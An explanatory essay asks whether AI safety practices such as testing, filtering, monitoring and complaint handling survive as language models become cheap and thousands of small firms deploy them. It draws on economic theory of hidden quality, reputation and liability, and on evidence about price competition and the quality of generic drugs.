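# Whether AI safety practices survive when capable models are cheap and thousands of small firms deploy them

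## Cheap models, small deployers and the comparison with generic drugs

Most firms that sell an AI product did not train the model inside it. They rent or download a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to respond to text, and write their own software around it. A firm that puts a model into a product or service is a deployer, whether or not it built the model. Capable models used to be too expensive for many small firms. Prices have since fallen so far that a two-person company can afford one, but a company that small probably has nobody whose job is safety.

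Safety practices here are what a firm does to prevent harm from its product: testing it, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring it in use, handling complaints and withdrawing faulty versions. These practices might spread with the models, because large companies build protections in and small firms get them free. They might also erode, because a firm with a thin margin (the price of a unit less the cost of making it properly) can save money on whatever its customers cannot see. A similar situation arose earlier with generic drugs, which are cheap copies of medicines whose patents have run out. Many firms sell nominally the same drug at low prices, through supply chains that buyers cannot see into.

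### One product along the chain

Imagine­d here as an example, an app tutors ten-year-olds in reading and arithmetic. Its supply chain starts with a model developer, a firm that trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it or publishes it. The developer chooses the training text, trains the model to decline certain requests, and decides when to replace one version with another. If the developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, the model is called open-weight. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it.

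A host runs the model on its own computers and sells access. OpenAI and Anthropic host their own models, while many competing firms may host the same open-weight model. The tutoring firm's software sends each child's message to the host through an API, the interface that carries requests and answers between them. The host can filter and log that traffic and suspend a customer. It can also change how it runs the model, and its customers may not notice.

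The tutoring firm, as deployer, picks the model and the host. It writes the standing instructions sent to the model before every message ("you are a patient tutor for children"), decides who can open an account and how long to keep conversations, and adds any filters of its own. It can also train the model further on its own examples. It can often replace one model with another by changing a line of code.

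The child can change only what they type. A parent or school can choose a different app, complain or stop paying, but usually doesn't know which model gives the answers. The tutoring firm often distributes its app through an app store, which can set conditions for the apps it carries or remove them. Any firm with such power over many deployers is a gatekeeper, and developers and hosts can be too.

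Nobody in this chain sees all of it. The developer has no contact with the children, and the tutoring firm does not know what text the model was trained on. A host with thousands of customers sees the messages but has little idea which come from a ten-year-old.

### How far models have become a commodity

A commodity model is one that buyers treat as interchangeable with its rivals, so it competes mainly on price. According to *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously* (Kannegieter, 2025), models become commodities when no firm can create and keep a lead in performance, because customers then have no reason to pay more for one model than for another that works as well. Kannegieter judged in March 2025 that this had not yet happened. The essay says commoditization would matter for safety because the policy and product teams at the big AI companies can restrain only the people who use those companies'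 models, and customers who can get similar performance elsewhere can avoid those restraints by switching.

The most visible change since then has been in price. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on an exam of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter after two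 years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level before competition removes it, which is roughly how a product becomes a commodity.

The exact rate of decline is less certain than the direction. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates ranging from a factor of about 3 a year to a factor of 1,000, depending on the test and the level of performance. Nils Lehr, commenting under Roodman and Bye's article, wrote that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so some of the decline may be due to subsidies. Those subsidies could end, and prices have already risen in at least one case. In August 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its price for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times its previous level, the first list-price rise for an open-weight model according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

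Still, the tutoring app would pay very little for the model itself. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in summer 2026, to $0.20 per million tokens of input and $1.20 per million tokens of output, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026). (A token is a word or part of one.) If a lesson takes 20 exchanges, each with 2,000 tokens going in and 200 coming out, it costs about 1.3 cents. A thousand children taking a hundred lessons a year would cost the firm about $1,300, which is less than a month's pay for one person to read conversations in most rich countries. Another of Roodman and Bye's readers, signing as Mira, expected this kind of gap, with the price of the model's output collapsing while the price of retries, checks and human sign-off falls much more slowly.

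Even as the price of last year's performance falls, this year's best model becomes a commodity only if rivals catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's current score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index.

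Other tests show longer lags. Barry put open-weight models 6 to 7 months behind in hacking and defence skills (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide to how a model will handle something nobody prepared it for, such as a ten-year-old's muddled question.

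For many products, though, a lag of three or even ten months makes little difference, because simple tasks don't need the best model available. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that almost nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025, but that the open-weight models of mid-2026 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that generated Anthropic's revenue. Half the developers in Mozilla's survey already used both open and closed models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights. That figure overstates how freely the average deployer switches, because OpenRouter's customers are the ones most inclined to shop around.

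The most capable models are the least commoditized. Mozilla noted that on 1 September 2026 the four highest-scoring models on a widely used index were all closed. Closed models' lead over open ones was widest in expert professional work, and they also did far better at finding several scattered facts in a very long document (89% against 41% for one pair of models). Few companies can afford to compete at this level. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reported that Anthropic has signed contracts for computing power worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

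Cheap models can also be closed. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argued that open models threaten the leading companies less than people suppose, because those companies also keep making any given level of performance cheaper. Luna is an example. If he is right, many small deployers may stay with a large developer's small model and keep whatever protections come with it. They also have a practical reason to stay. Mozilla found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, mostly because they lack good tools.

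How many deployers there are, nobody knows. The nearest figures count something else:

- OpenAI claimed more than two million businesses in July 2026, as TechRepublic reported. Shein (2025), in *OpenAI Hits 1 Million Business Customers*, had reported half that number nine months earlier, and it mixed firms that only use OpenAI's products with firms that build on its models.
- Searchlab (2026) gives four million developers on OpenAI's platform in October 2025. Many developers may work for one firm, or for none.
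- Anthropic told investors that more than 11,900 organisations and heavy individual users had each brought in at least $100,000 over a year, according to Rijo.

The tutoring firm's $1,300 bill would fall far below Anthropic's threshold. If the firm ran an open-weight model on rented machines, no developer's figures would include it. It is safe to say that there are thousands of deployers, and plausible that there are hundreds of thousands, but any count of the small ones is a guess.

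### What the tutoring firm would have to do

A deployer gets some safeguards from the model or the host without doing anything itself, such as the model's training to decline requests for self-harm instructions. These are called inherited safeguards. Other safeguards require the deployer to do work for each product.

| Part of safety practice | What the tutoring firm may inherit | What it still has to do |
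|---|---|---|
| Testing | The developer's tests of the general model | Try the app with the questions and moods of ten-year-olds |
| Filtering | Trained refusals, and the host's filters if it runs any | Set limits that suit children, and decide what a child sees after a blocked answer |
| Monitoring | The host's watch for gross abuse | Read a sample of conversations and notice a child in distress |
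| Complaints | Almost nothing | Answer parents, find the conversation, fix the cause |
| Withdrawal | The developer's repair of a faulty model | Keep an earlier version ready, and someone with the authority to switch back |

A developer pays once for a safeguard in the model and spreads the cost over all its customers, but each deployer has to pay for its own testing. A decent set of test conversations costs about the same to write whether a firm serves a thousand pupils or a million, so the smaller firm pays about a thousand times as much per pupil.

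### Three measures of survival

Safety practice could survive in the sense that the share of deployments with a given safeguard holds up. It could survive in the sense that the safeguard still works well wherever a firm has one. Or one could ask only about total harm, which also depends on how much people use the products:

$$H = \sum_i u_i h_i$$

where $u_i$ is the number of conversations in deployment $i$ and $h_i$ is the average harm per conversation. These measures can move apart, as some invented numbers show. Let every app handle 100,000 conversations a year, and let ten of those produce a harmful answer if the app has no filter.

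| Case | Apps | Apps with a filter | Harmful answers a filter stops | Harmful answers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 1,900 |
| Growth alone | 10,000 | 90% | 90% | 19,000 |
| A filter everywhere, but a poor one | 10,000 | 100% | 50% | 50,000 |
| Fewer filters, but a model with a tenth of the harmful answers | 10,000 | 60% | 90% | 4,600 |

In the "growth alone" case, nothing has eroded, but harm is ten times higher. If a survey only checked whether firms had a filter, the case with the most harm would score best. With the better model, the average app is about four times safer than at the start, even though a third of the coverage has gone, but total harm has still more than doubled. More use also brings more benefit, so a rise in total harm does not by itself show that the apps were a mistake.

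### Why generic drugs, and where the comparison fails

Since 1984 American law has let a firm copy an off-patent medicine without repeating the original clinical trials. The firm must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its version has the same active ingredient, strength, form and route into the body, though fillers and coatings may differ. It must also show that the body absorbs the copy in nearly the same way. For a pill, researchers usually give a few dozen healthy volunteers both versions at different times and compare the drug's peak concentration in the blood and total exposure over time. For each measure, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of copy to original must lie between 80% and 125%.

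The volunteers take pills from one batch. For the thousands of later batches that patients will take, the FDA relies largely on good manufacturing practice, the legal quality rules for drug plants. These rules set aims and leave much of the method to the firm. A plant must have suitable equipment, trained staff and written procedures, test each batch before release, and investigate failures. The firm largely decides how often to service a machine, how much to spend on training and how hard to look for the cause of a bad result.

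The comparison with generic drugs is apt because buyers in both markets cannot readily see differences in quality. A patient cannot taste an impurity, and a pharmacist choosing between two approved copies sees the same name and strength at two prices. Two hosts can offer the same open-weight model under the same name but run it with different care. Two tutoring firms can advertise the same model when only one has ever tested its app on a child's questions, and a parent sees a friendly chat window either way. It is disputed how much thin margins have harmed the quality of generics, but the conditions for harm exist in both trades.

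The comparison with generic drugs fits hosts better than deployers, because customers can see differences between apps and prefer some to others. A regulator also certifies every generic as equivalent to an existing drug before it goes on sale, but no regulator does this for AI products such as tutoring apps.

Software can also change daily. A tested batch of pills stays more or less the same until its expiry date, but an app may have a new model behind it the day after it passes its tests, so any certificate is soon out of date. However, a tutoring firm can correct every copy of its app within minutes, while a drug company has to trace bottles through wholesalers and pharmacies.

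A drug plant pays for cleanliness and testing with every batch. A software safeguard is mostly a one-time expense, apart from the computing that a filter uses, and a good one can be copied to every deployer for almost nothing. Flaws copy just as easily, so one fault in a popular model can appear in thousands of products on the same day.

Finally, an inspector can test an app remotely. Laboratories buy pills and analyse them, but they need instruments, and each result covers one batch. Anyone with an account can send the tutoring app a thousand messages written as if by a child and read the replies. That would expose a missing filter, but not whether anyone at the firm reads complaints. A firm that can recognise the tester's account can also give it better answers than children get.

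## How thin margins change the incentive to spend on safety

A parent choosing a tutoring app cannot tell whether the firm that makes it reads complaints. A firm that reads them has higher costs but has to compete on price with firms that do not.

### Markets where buyers cannot judge quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how badly such a market can fail. Suppose car quality, $x$, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at $x$ and a buyer values it at $1.5x$, so both would gain from every sale. But buyers cannot see $x$. At a price $p$, only owners of cars with $x$ below $p$ will sell. The cars on offer then have an average quality of $p/2$, worth $0.75p$ to a buyer, so nobody will pay $p$. The same is true at every price, so nobody sells a car.

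Few real markets collapse like this, and trade in the example would resume if buyers valued the cars at twice what their owners did. But Akerlof's explanation of why quality falls applies more widely. When buyers judge each seller by the average of all sellers, a seller who improves a product pays for the whole improvement but raises the average only slightly, and every competitor shares the benefit.

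A tutoring firm can add or drop a safeguard every month, whereas the quality of Akerlof's used cars is mostly settled before they go on sale. Akerlof's sellers also know what they are selling, while a two-person firm that has never tested its app on a child's questions may honestly believe that it is safe. The firm's ignorance probably makes little difference to the children, because a firm that gains nothing from making its app safer has no incentive to test it.

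Akerlof listed several institutions that keep real markets working, including guarantees, licences, chains and brand names. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying from the firm again. Without such institutions, careful firms should lose market share to careless ones. If careful AI firms charged more and kept their market share even where customers could not tell them from careless ones, Akerlof's argument would not apply to this market.

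### How much profit a firm needs to have at stake

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked whether the threat of losing customers is enough to keep quality up when nobody can enforce a promise in court. They assumed that if a firm cheats one customer, all of its customers know by the next period and leave for good. Even then, a firm that sells at the competitive price, which just covers its costs, will always cheat, because it makes no profit on future customers and so loses nothing when they go. To keep quality up, customers have to pay more than the product costs to make, and Klein and Leffler compared this extra amount to "protection money".

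The size of this extra follows from comparing two plans. Let $m$ be the firm's margin per unit when it makes the product properly, $s$ the amount it saves per unit by cutting safety, and $r$ the interest rate per period. A firm that stays safe earns $m$ in every period. Discounted to the present, that is worth

$$m + \frac{m}{1+r} + \frac{m}{(1+r)^2} + \dots = m\,\frac{1+r}{r}$$

If the firm cuts safety instead and buyers take $T$ periods to notice, it earns $m+s$ for $T$ periods and then nothing:

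$$(m+s)\,\frac{1+r}{r}\left[1-(1+r)^{-T}\right]$$

Staying safe pays at least as well when the first amount is no smaller than the second. The common factor cancels, and the rest rearranges to

$$m \ge s\left[(1+r)^T - 1\right]$$

In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (working paper 1980, journal article 1983), Shapiro derives the same result for a market with free entry. If buyers take one period to learn a product's quality, the price must exceed cost by the interest rate per period, $r$, times what the firm would save by making the worst product it could legally sell.

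Suppose a safeguard costs 10 cents a unit and the interest rate is 10% a year. The middle column below gives the minimum margin at which a firm will keep the safeguard. The right-hand column gives the minimum for a firm that also has a one-in-five chance of closing each year for unrelated reasons, which is equivalent to raising its interest rate to 37.5%.

| Years before buyers notice | Margin needed, firm sure to survive | Margin needed, firm that may close |
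|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.01 | $0.04 |
| 5 | $0.06 | $0.39 |
| 10 | $0.16 | $2.32 |

Competition and hidden quality both make a firm more likely to cheat. Competition lowers the margin, $m$. A firm with a margin of 5 cents keeps the safeguard if buyers would notice its absence within about four years, but if rivals force the margin down to 2 cents, buyers have to notice within two. Hidden quality raises $T$, the time buyers take to notice. Shapiro gave safety features as an example of something buyers may be unable to detect even after purchase. If buyers have only a fixed chance $d$ of noticing in each period, the required margin is $sr/d$, which is 10 cents if the chance is 10% a year and a dollar, or ten times the cost of the safeguard, if it is 1%. A filter that matters to one child in 100,000 is much closer to the second case, so the fear of losing customers will do little to keep it in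 place.

When safety is a fixed cost, the condition depends on total profit, as multiplying both sides by the number of pupils shows. Suppose the tutoring firm pays someone $20,000 a year to read conversations and answer complaints, however many pupils it has. If parents would take five years to notice that nobody was reading, the firm needs a profit of about $12,200 a year to make the reader worth keeping. That is just over a cent per pupil for a firm with a million pupils, but $12.21 for a firm with a thousand. A small total profit is therefore more of a danger than a thin margin, and when a thousand firms split a market, most of them have small profits even if margins don't fall.

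In Klein and Leffler's account, buyers know what a good product costs to make and treat too low a price as a warning, which keeps careless firms from undercutting careful ones. This is hard to do with AI products because model prices are falling so fast. A parent who sees a tutoring app at half the usual price cannot tell whether the firm has switched to a cheaper model or stopped reading complaints.

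Their reassurance fits software poorly in other ways too:

- Klein and Leffler assumed that a firm caught cheating cannot come back under a new name. A small app maker can often do that in a week.
- They showed that a high enough price will keep firms honest as long as a cheat cannot expand too much, which at 5% interest means no more than about twentyfold. A factory could hardly do so. An app can rent the computing for it in an afternoon, although it would still have to find the customers.
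- A firm with money sunk in things it cannot resell, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit the shop, loses that money if customers leave, so the investment works like collateral. A deployer that rents its model by the token and its servers by the hour has put up very little.

If a firm and its customers both know when it will close, no margin is high enough to stop the firm from cheating on safety. Customers will expect it to cheat in the last period and will pay less then, so the firm has no reason to hold back in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A high margin can still deter cheating if the closing date is uncertain, but founders who plan to sell or shut down within a year know more about the date than their customers do.

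Klein and Leffler also assumed that managers put no value on honesty itself, but many founders do, particularly those whose own children use the app. One could test the theory by checking whether, among firms of similar size, those with higher profits keep more of the safeguards that customers cannot see. If profit made no difference, something other than reputation would have to explain why firms keep them.

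### Firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause

A court can punish a firm even if its customers never noticed anything wrong, but it can take only what the firm has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, because the other $70,000 falls on the victim.

Suppose a failure of the tutoring app would do $500,000 of harm, and a $5,000 safeguard would cut this year's chance of it from 3% to 1%. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents $10,000 of expected harm. But if the firm owns only $30,000, its owners can lose no more than that. The safeguard then reduces their expected loss by only 2% of $30,000, or $600, so they won't buy it.

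How rich a firm must be for the safeguard to be worth buying depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, so the safeguard pays for itself only once the firm has $250,000 to lose. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm owes nothing even if the harm occurs. Buying the safeguard therefore frees it from the whole 3% risk, and about $167,000 is enough. Shavell proved more generally that very poor firms take no care under either rule. Among richer firms, care rises gradually with assets under strict liability. Under negligence, it jumps to the proper level while the firm's assets are still smaller than the harm it could cause.

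The cap on losses affects which products firms launch as well as how carefully they run them. A firm that would have to pay for all the harm done by a companion chatbot for lonely teenagers, for example, might decide not to sell one, while a firm with only $30,000 to lose has less reason to hold back.

Insurance could cover the losses a firm can't pay, but firms with few assets have less reason to buy it. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that someone else would otherwise bear. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require firms to hold a minimum amount of money. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that such rules can keep firms with few assets out of a market even when they ought to be in it. Compulsory insurance also tends to make firms more careful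 when insurers can observe how careful they are, but weakens the incentive when insurers can't. An insurer that only tested an app remotely would see just part of the care the firm had taken.

All this assumes that owners keep their own savings when their company goes bankrupt, and that money is what they fear losing. Comparing small firms with large ones can mislead, because small firms may take less care not only because they have few assets, but also because they have fewer pupils to share the fixed cost of safety. A fair test would compare firms of the same size, with the same insurance, but with different amounts of assets that a court could take. If the poorer firms were just as careful, Shavell's argument would explain little about AI deployers.

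### A reputation shared with other firms

Firms share a reputation when customers can't tell them apart. A parent who reads that an AI tutor told a child how to hurt himself may not remember which tutor it was, and may give up on all of them. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) showed that new members of a group can suffer for what earlier members did, long after those members have left. A careful firm that enters a market with a bad reputation would therefore start at a disadvantage.

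Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, worked out how the number of firms matters. In their model, $N$ identical firms sell under one name, and buyers cannot trace a product to the firm that made it. Buyers learn the average quality after a delay and pay accordingly. Quality settles where

$$p'(R) = \left(1 + \frac{rN}{\sigma}\right)c'(q)$$

Here $p'(R)$ is the extra price buyers pay for a slightly better reputation, $c'(q)$ is the extra cost of slightly better quality, and $\sigma$ measures how fast buyers learn. Suppose $r$ is 10% and $\sigma$ is 1. A firm that shares its name with no one keeps improving its product until another dollar of cost would add only $1.10 to the price. Ten firms sharing a name stop when another dollar would still add $2, and a thousand firms stop when it would add $101. Each firm pays the full cost of its own improvement but raises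 average quality by only $1/N$ of that improvement, so with a thousand firms hardly any improvement is worth making.

Winfree and McCluskey applied this theory to Washington State apples. The state's grading system rewarded growers for colour, shape and size, which shoppers can see, and largely ignored taste. Growers had begun to worry that the Red Delicious no longer tasted good, and its price had fallen below that of every other variety. The case illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, since tastes in fruit may have changed for other reasons. An AI equivalent would be a tutoring app that has a charming voice and answers quickly, but whose responses to a distressed child nobody had tested.

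The argument about shared reputation is weaker for apps than for apples in a supermarket bin, because apps have names and most of the apples don't. If customers can trace quality to a particular firm, that firm gets the full reward for improving it, and the result no longer holds. The argument is stronger for hosts that run the same open-weight model, because a deployer who gets poor answers may blame the model rather than the host. It is also stronger for the unbranded chatbots that small shops put on their websites. If one AI tutor harmed a child and its rivals lost no customers, that would indicate that the firms don't share much of a reputation.

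### Newcomers under less scrutiny

Small firms may also gain from facing less scrutiny. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) analyses a simplified market in which an established company and a newcomer each train a system on their own data. Each company labels some training examples with the most useful answer and the rest with the safest. The two answers differ, so making a system safer makes it less useful. Each company makes its system as useful as it can without exceeding a limit on unsafe behaviour, beyond which its reputation would suffer. The newcomer's limit is looser because regulators concentrate on the largest systems and the public is less likely to discover a small company's failures.

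They then calculated the market-entry threshold, which is the smallest number of training examples that lets the newcomer perform at least as well as the established company while staying within its own safety limit. One might expect a newcomer to have no hope against a company with unlimited data. But unlimited data cannot remove the loss of usefulness that the established company accepts for the sake of safety. A newcomer with no safety limit can train purely for usefulness, and its errors keep shrinking as it adds data, so at some finite amount it catches up. Ignoring constant factors, the threshold is

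$$N_E^* \approx \left(\sqrt{L}-\sqrt{\tau}\right)^{-2/\nu}$$

where $L$ measures how far the useful answers are from the safe ones, $\tau$ is the established company's limit on unsafe behaviour (assumed to be below $L$), and $\nu$ is the rate at which extra data reduces error. The threshold is lower when the established company has a stricter limit or when safety and usefulness conflict more. With $\nu = 0.34$, an estimate for language models, halving the difference in brackets multiplies the data that the newcomer needs by about 60.

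While the established company has little data, the newcomer needs about as much. In a middle range, a 16-fold increase in the established company's data raises the amount the newcomer needs only eightfold. Beyond that range, more data for the established company barely raises that amount. The newcomer's advantage disappears as the two companies' safety limits converge, and the amount of data it needs against a rival with unlimited data then grows without bound.

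Jagadeesan and colleagues saw a benefit in this, since it makes it harder for a few companies to dominate, but they also warned of a "race to the bottom for safety". Their analysis doesn't cover firms that build on someone else's model, so it applies to the tutoring firm only by analogy, with money and effort in place of data. A tutoring app that answers every question and never stops a lesson to fetch a parent might please children more than a careful one, and an unknown firm can risk selling it. The argument holds only if customers choose by performance alone and safety reduces performance. It would fail if the newcomers that won customers turned out to be as safe as the companies that lost them.

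This pressure can also reach the largest developers, whose safeguards small firms inherit. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, October 2025) found that at least six developers' safety policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to how risky a model is compared with competitors' models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies allowed them to relax some protections if a competitor passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protections, though OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the competitor. The reasoning is that one more model with relaxed safeguards adds little risk if a similar one is already available. Williams and colleagues replied that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users. Total harm could rise considerably if a company with many users relaxed its safeguards to match a company with few.

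### When safety helps a firm to sell

Almost all of these arguments depend on customers being unable to see how safe a product is. If they could see it immediately, $T$ would be zero and a firm would need no margin to stay honest. Williams and colleagues suggested that a developer known for safety may even earn a "trust premium" that attracts customers, partners and staff, and may be better prepared for new regulation and better protected if something goes wrong.

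Parents may be unable to judge a tutoring app, but a school district that buys it for 5,000 pupils can ask for test results, talk to other districts and put conditions in the contract. If the district checks every year and provides half the firm's income, the firm would soon lose a great deal of income by dropping a safeguard. Families who subscribe on their own would benefit too, because a firm would seldom maintain a second, less safe version for them.

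Cheap models also make some safeguards cheaper. A second model that checked every message might cost about as much as the tutoring model, or roughly $1.30 a child each year. If parents would take five years to notice that the check had gone, the firm would need a margin of only 79 cents a child to keep it, compared with $12.21 for the part-time reader. These lower costs may be the best reason to expect safety to spread with cheap models, although an automatic check cannot phone a worried parent. Deployers have even less reason to remove safeguards built into the model, because they pay nothing to keep them. Shapiro similarly concluded that when minimum standards improve the worst product a firm can sell, the firm gains less by cheating, and customers need to pay a smaller premium to keep it honest.

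The claim that cheap models free up money for safety is weaker. Suppose the tutoring firm's yearly model bill fell from $13,000 to $1,300. The $11,700 it saved would pay more than half the cost of the part-time reader. But its rivals' bills would fall too, and if they cut prices, it would have to cut its own. Only a firm with some protection from competition could keep the money, and it would still have to decide to spend it on something parents cannot see.

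Large buyers can only reward what they know how to check. If a district asks for a certificate, firms will supply one, much as growers produced redder apples when Washington's grading system rewarded color. The hopeful view would be wrong if firms that could prove their apps were safer won no more contracts and charged no more than other firms, or if contracts with large buyers changed firms' paperwork but not their apps.

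## What price competition did to the quality of generic drugs

Generic drugs offer a test of these arguments because their makers have competed on price for four decades. Researchers can't easily observe what happens inside the plants, so they infer quality from recalls, reports of harmed patients and laboratory tests, each of which misses some quality problems.

### Recalls in crowded markets

If competition leads firms to neglect quality, recalls should be more common where competition is stronger. Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018) tested this in *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* by combining recall records with the Orange Book, the FDA's annual list of approved drugs. They measured competition between products using the Orange Book's record of whether each drug is an original or a generic copy. According to Roddel (2018),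 in *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry*, they studied 939 recalls at 64 firms from 2002 to 2014.

More competition was associated with more recalls for serious faults (Classes 1 and 2) but fewer for minor ones (Class 3). Class 1 and Class 2 recalls are for faults that could kill a patient or do harm that medicine can reverse, while Class 3 recalls are for faults such as small labelling errors.

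Ball and colleagues suspected that minor recalls fell because firms were skipping recalls they should have made. Managers have little choice about recalling a drug that might kill someone, but they have to judge whether a smudged label needs a recall, and a recall costs money and may send customers to a competitor. Suppose a plant has 10 minor faults a year and recalls the product for 8 of them. If competition makes its managers careless and all its faults increase by half, it will have 15 minor faults and should make 12 minor recalls at the same rate. If it makes only 6, it is recalling for 40% of its minor faults instead of 80%.

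Under-reporting is an inference, because nobody counted the faults that led to no recall. Competition might also have made firms better at printing labels, though it would be odd for a plant to take more care over trivial faults while neglecting dangerous ones. The researchers suggested that the FDA look more closely at customer complaints about firms with many competitors. If those firms received more complaints about minor faults but recalled fewer products for them, the case for under-reporting would be much stronger.

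The rise in serious recalls has other possible explanations. When many firms make a drug, withdrawing one version is unlikely to leave patients without treatment, so firms and regulators may be more willing to recall it. Drugs with many competitors also tend to be older, and the plants that make them may be older too. The study was observational, so the association it found over 12 years doesn't prove that competition caused the rise.

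A tutoring firm has far more discretion in handling faults than a drug company. No agency classifies its faults, and it can usually fix one without telling anybody. A low number of announced faults would therefore be poor evidence that its app was safe.

### The same drugs from India and the United States

Reports of harm to patients avoid part of this problem, because patients and doctors can make them even if the manufacturer would rather keep quiet. Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, used such reports to compare generics made in different countries. The FDA does not publish which plant makes which drug, so they extracted plant identifiers from a database of drug labels.

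They then matched each drug with others that had the same active ingredient, form (a tablet, for instance) and route into the body. Otherwise, if Indian plants made more cancer drugs and American plants made more antihistamines, Indian drugs would appear in more reports of death simply because the people taking them were sicker. Comparing tablets of one heart medicine with tablets of the same medicine removes most of that difference.

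The sample contained 2,443 drugs. According to The Medical Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*, 1,284 came from emerging economies, 93% of them from India, and 1,159 came from advanced economies, mainly the United States. Noh and colleagues counted only adverse events that were unexpected and had serious outcomes, such as hospitalisation, disability or death. Known side effects should turn up with any version of a drug, so unexpected events are more likely to reveal a manufacturing problem. Drugs made in India had 54% more of these events than their American equivalents, after adjustment for the volume sold and other factors.

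Drugs that had been on the market for years accounted for the entire difference. John Gray, one of the researchers, said in a news release from the Kelley School of Business that older drugs get cheaper as competition intensifies, which may lead firms to cut costs in ways that compromise quality.

The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 large drug companies, rejected the study. Its reply, as the Deccan Herald reported it, contained several objections to the data:

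- An adverse event report shows that a patient took a drug and that something bad happened. It does not show that the drug was the cause, and often no doctor has confirmed the details.
- The FDA's database counts reports but not the people who took each drug, so a popular drug can look dangerous.
- Some people and firms report more readily than others.

Adjusting for sales resolves much of the second objection, though a drug's sales only roughly indicate how many people took it and for how long. Ball, who also worked on this study, addressed the first and third in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (2025), arguing that errors in the reports should be random. Random errors would make a real difference harder to find and be unlikely to create a false one.

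But the errors may not be random. Patients and doctors often report a problem to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the FDA, and some manufacturers may do this more diligently than others. Cheaper versions may also go to hospitals and insurers with sicker patients. Identifying the product can be difficult too. *An Algorithm to Identify Generic Drugs* (2017) noted that there was no reliable way to pick out generics in the database. Noh and colleagues linked reports to plants through FDA approval numbers, which works only when a report is attached to the right number.

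Prejudice against Indian drugs is a less convincing explanation. The Alliance pointed out that every pack shows the manufacturer's full address, but most American patients receive their pills in a bottle filled by the pharmacy, so they are unlikely to know where the pills came from.

The Alliance also disputed that low cost implies low quality. Indian firms pay less for labour, run large automated plants and often make their own active ingredients, so they can charge less without lowering quality. Inspection results give this some support. In fiscal 2025 the FDA gave its worst grade in 17.9% of its inspections in India and 21.6% of those in the United States, though it has usually given Indian plants advance notice of a visit.

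The study is also weaker evidence about competition than about location. Indian and American tablets of the same drug compete in the same market, so the number of competitors cannot explain why one does worse. The study is evidence about competition only if older drugs have thinner margins and Indian plants responded by cutting costs in ways that American plants did not. Older Indian drugs might do worse for some other reason, such as equipment that nobody has replaced since the drug was approved. ScienceAlert reported that Noh and colleagues urged the FDA, which has much more detailed data, to find out which part of manufacturing or supply was responsible. Comparing plants in one country that make the same drug at different margins would test the role of price more directly.

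### Neglected plants and shortages

Neglect at a drug plant becomes visible when production has to stop. In 2011 the FDA recorded 251 drug shortages, and 73% of them involved sterile injectables, which hospitals give by needle or drip. These included cancer treatments, the anaesthetic propofol and the adrenaline kept on emergency trolleys. Woodcock and Wosinska, who worked at the FDA's drug centre, argued in 2013 that market economics were driving the shortages.

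Hospitals assume that all approved versions of an injectable are equally good, so they buy the cheapest. A firm that replaces an ageing production line pays for the new one but cannot charge more for the drugs it makes. Firms therefore put off maintenance and replacement, and nothing goes wrong for years. Eventually microbes or particles contaminate a batch, and the firm has to stop the line to find out why. Usually only a few lines make a given injectable, and the other manufacturers have little or no spare capacity, so hospitals run short and only then learn about the neglect.

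People in the industry also blame quality problems for shortages. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Drug Shortages* (2017) cites a survey in which pharmaceutical engineers named compliance, manufacturing and quality problems, taken together, as the most important cause. This explains why production lines stop, but not why the quality problems arose. Stricter inspections could close more lines even if the plants were no worse than before.

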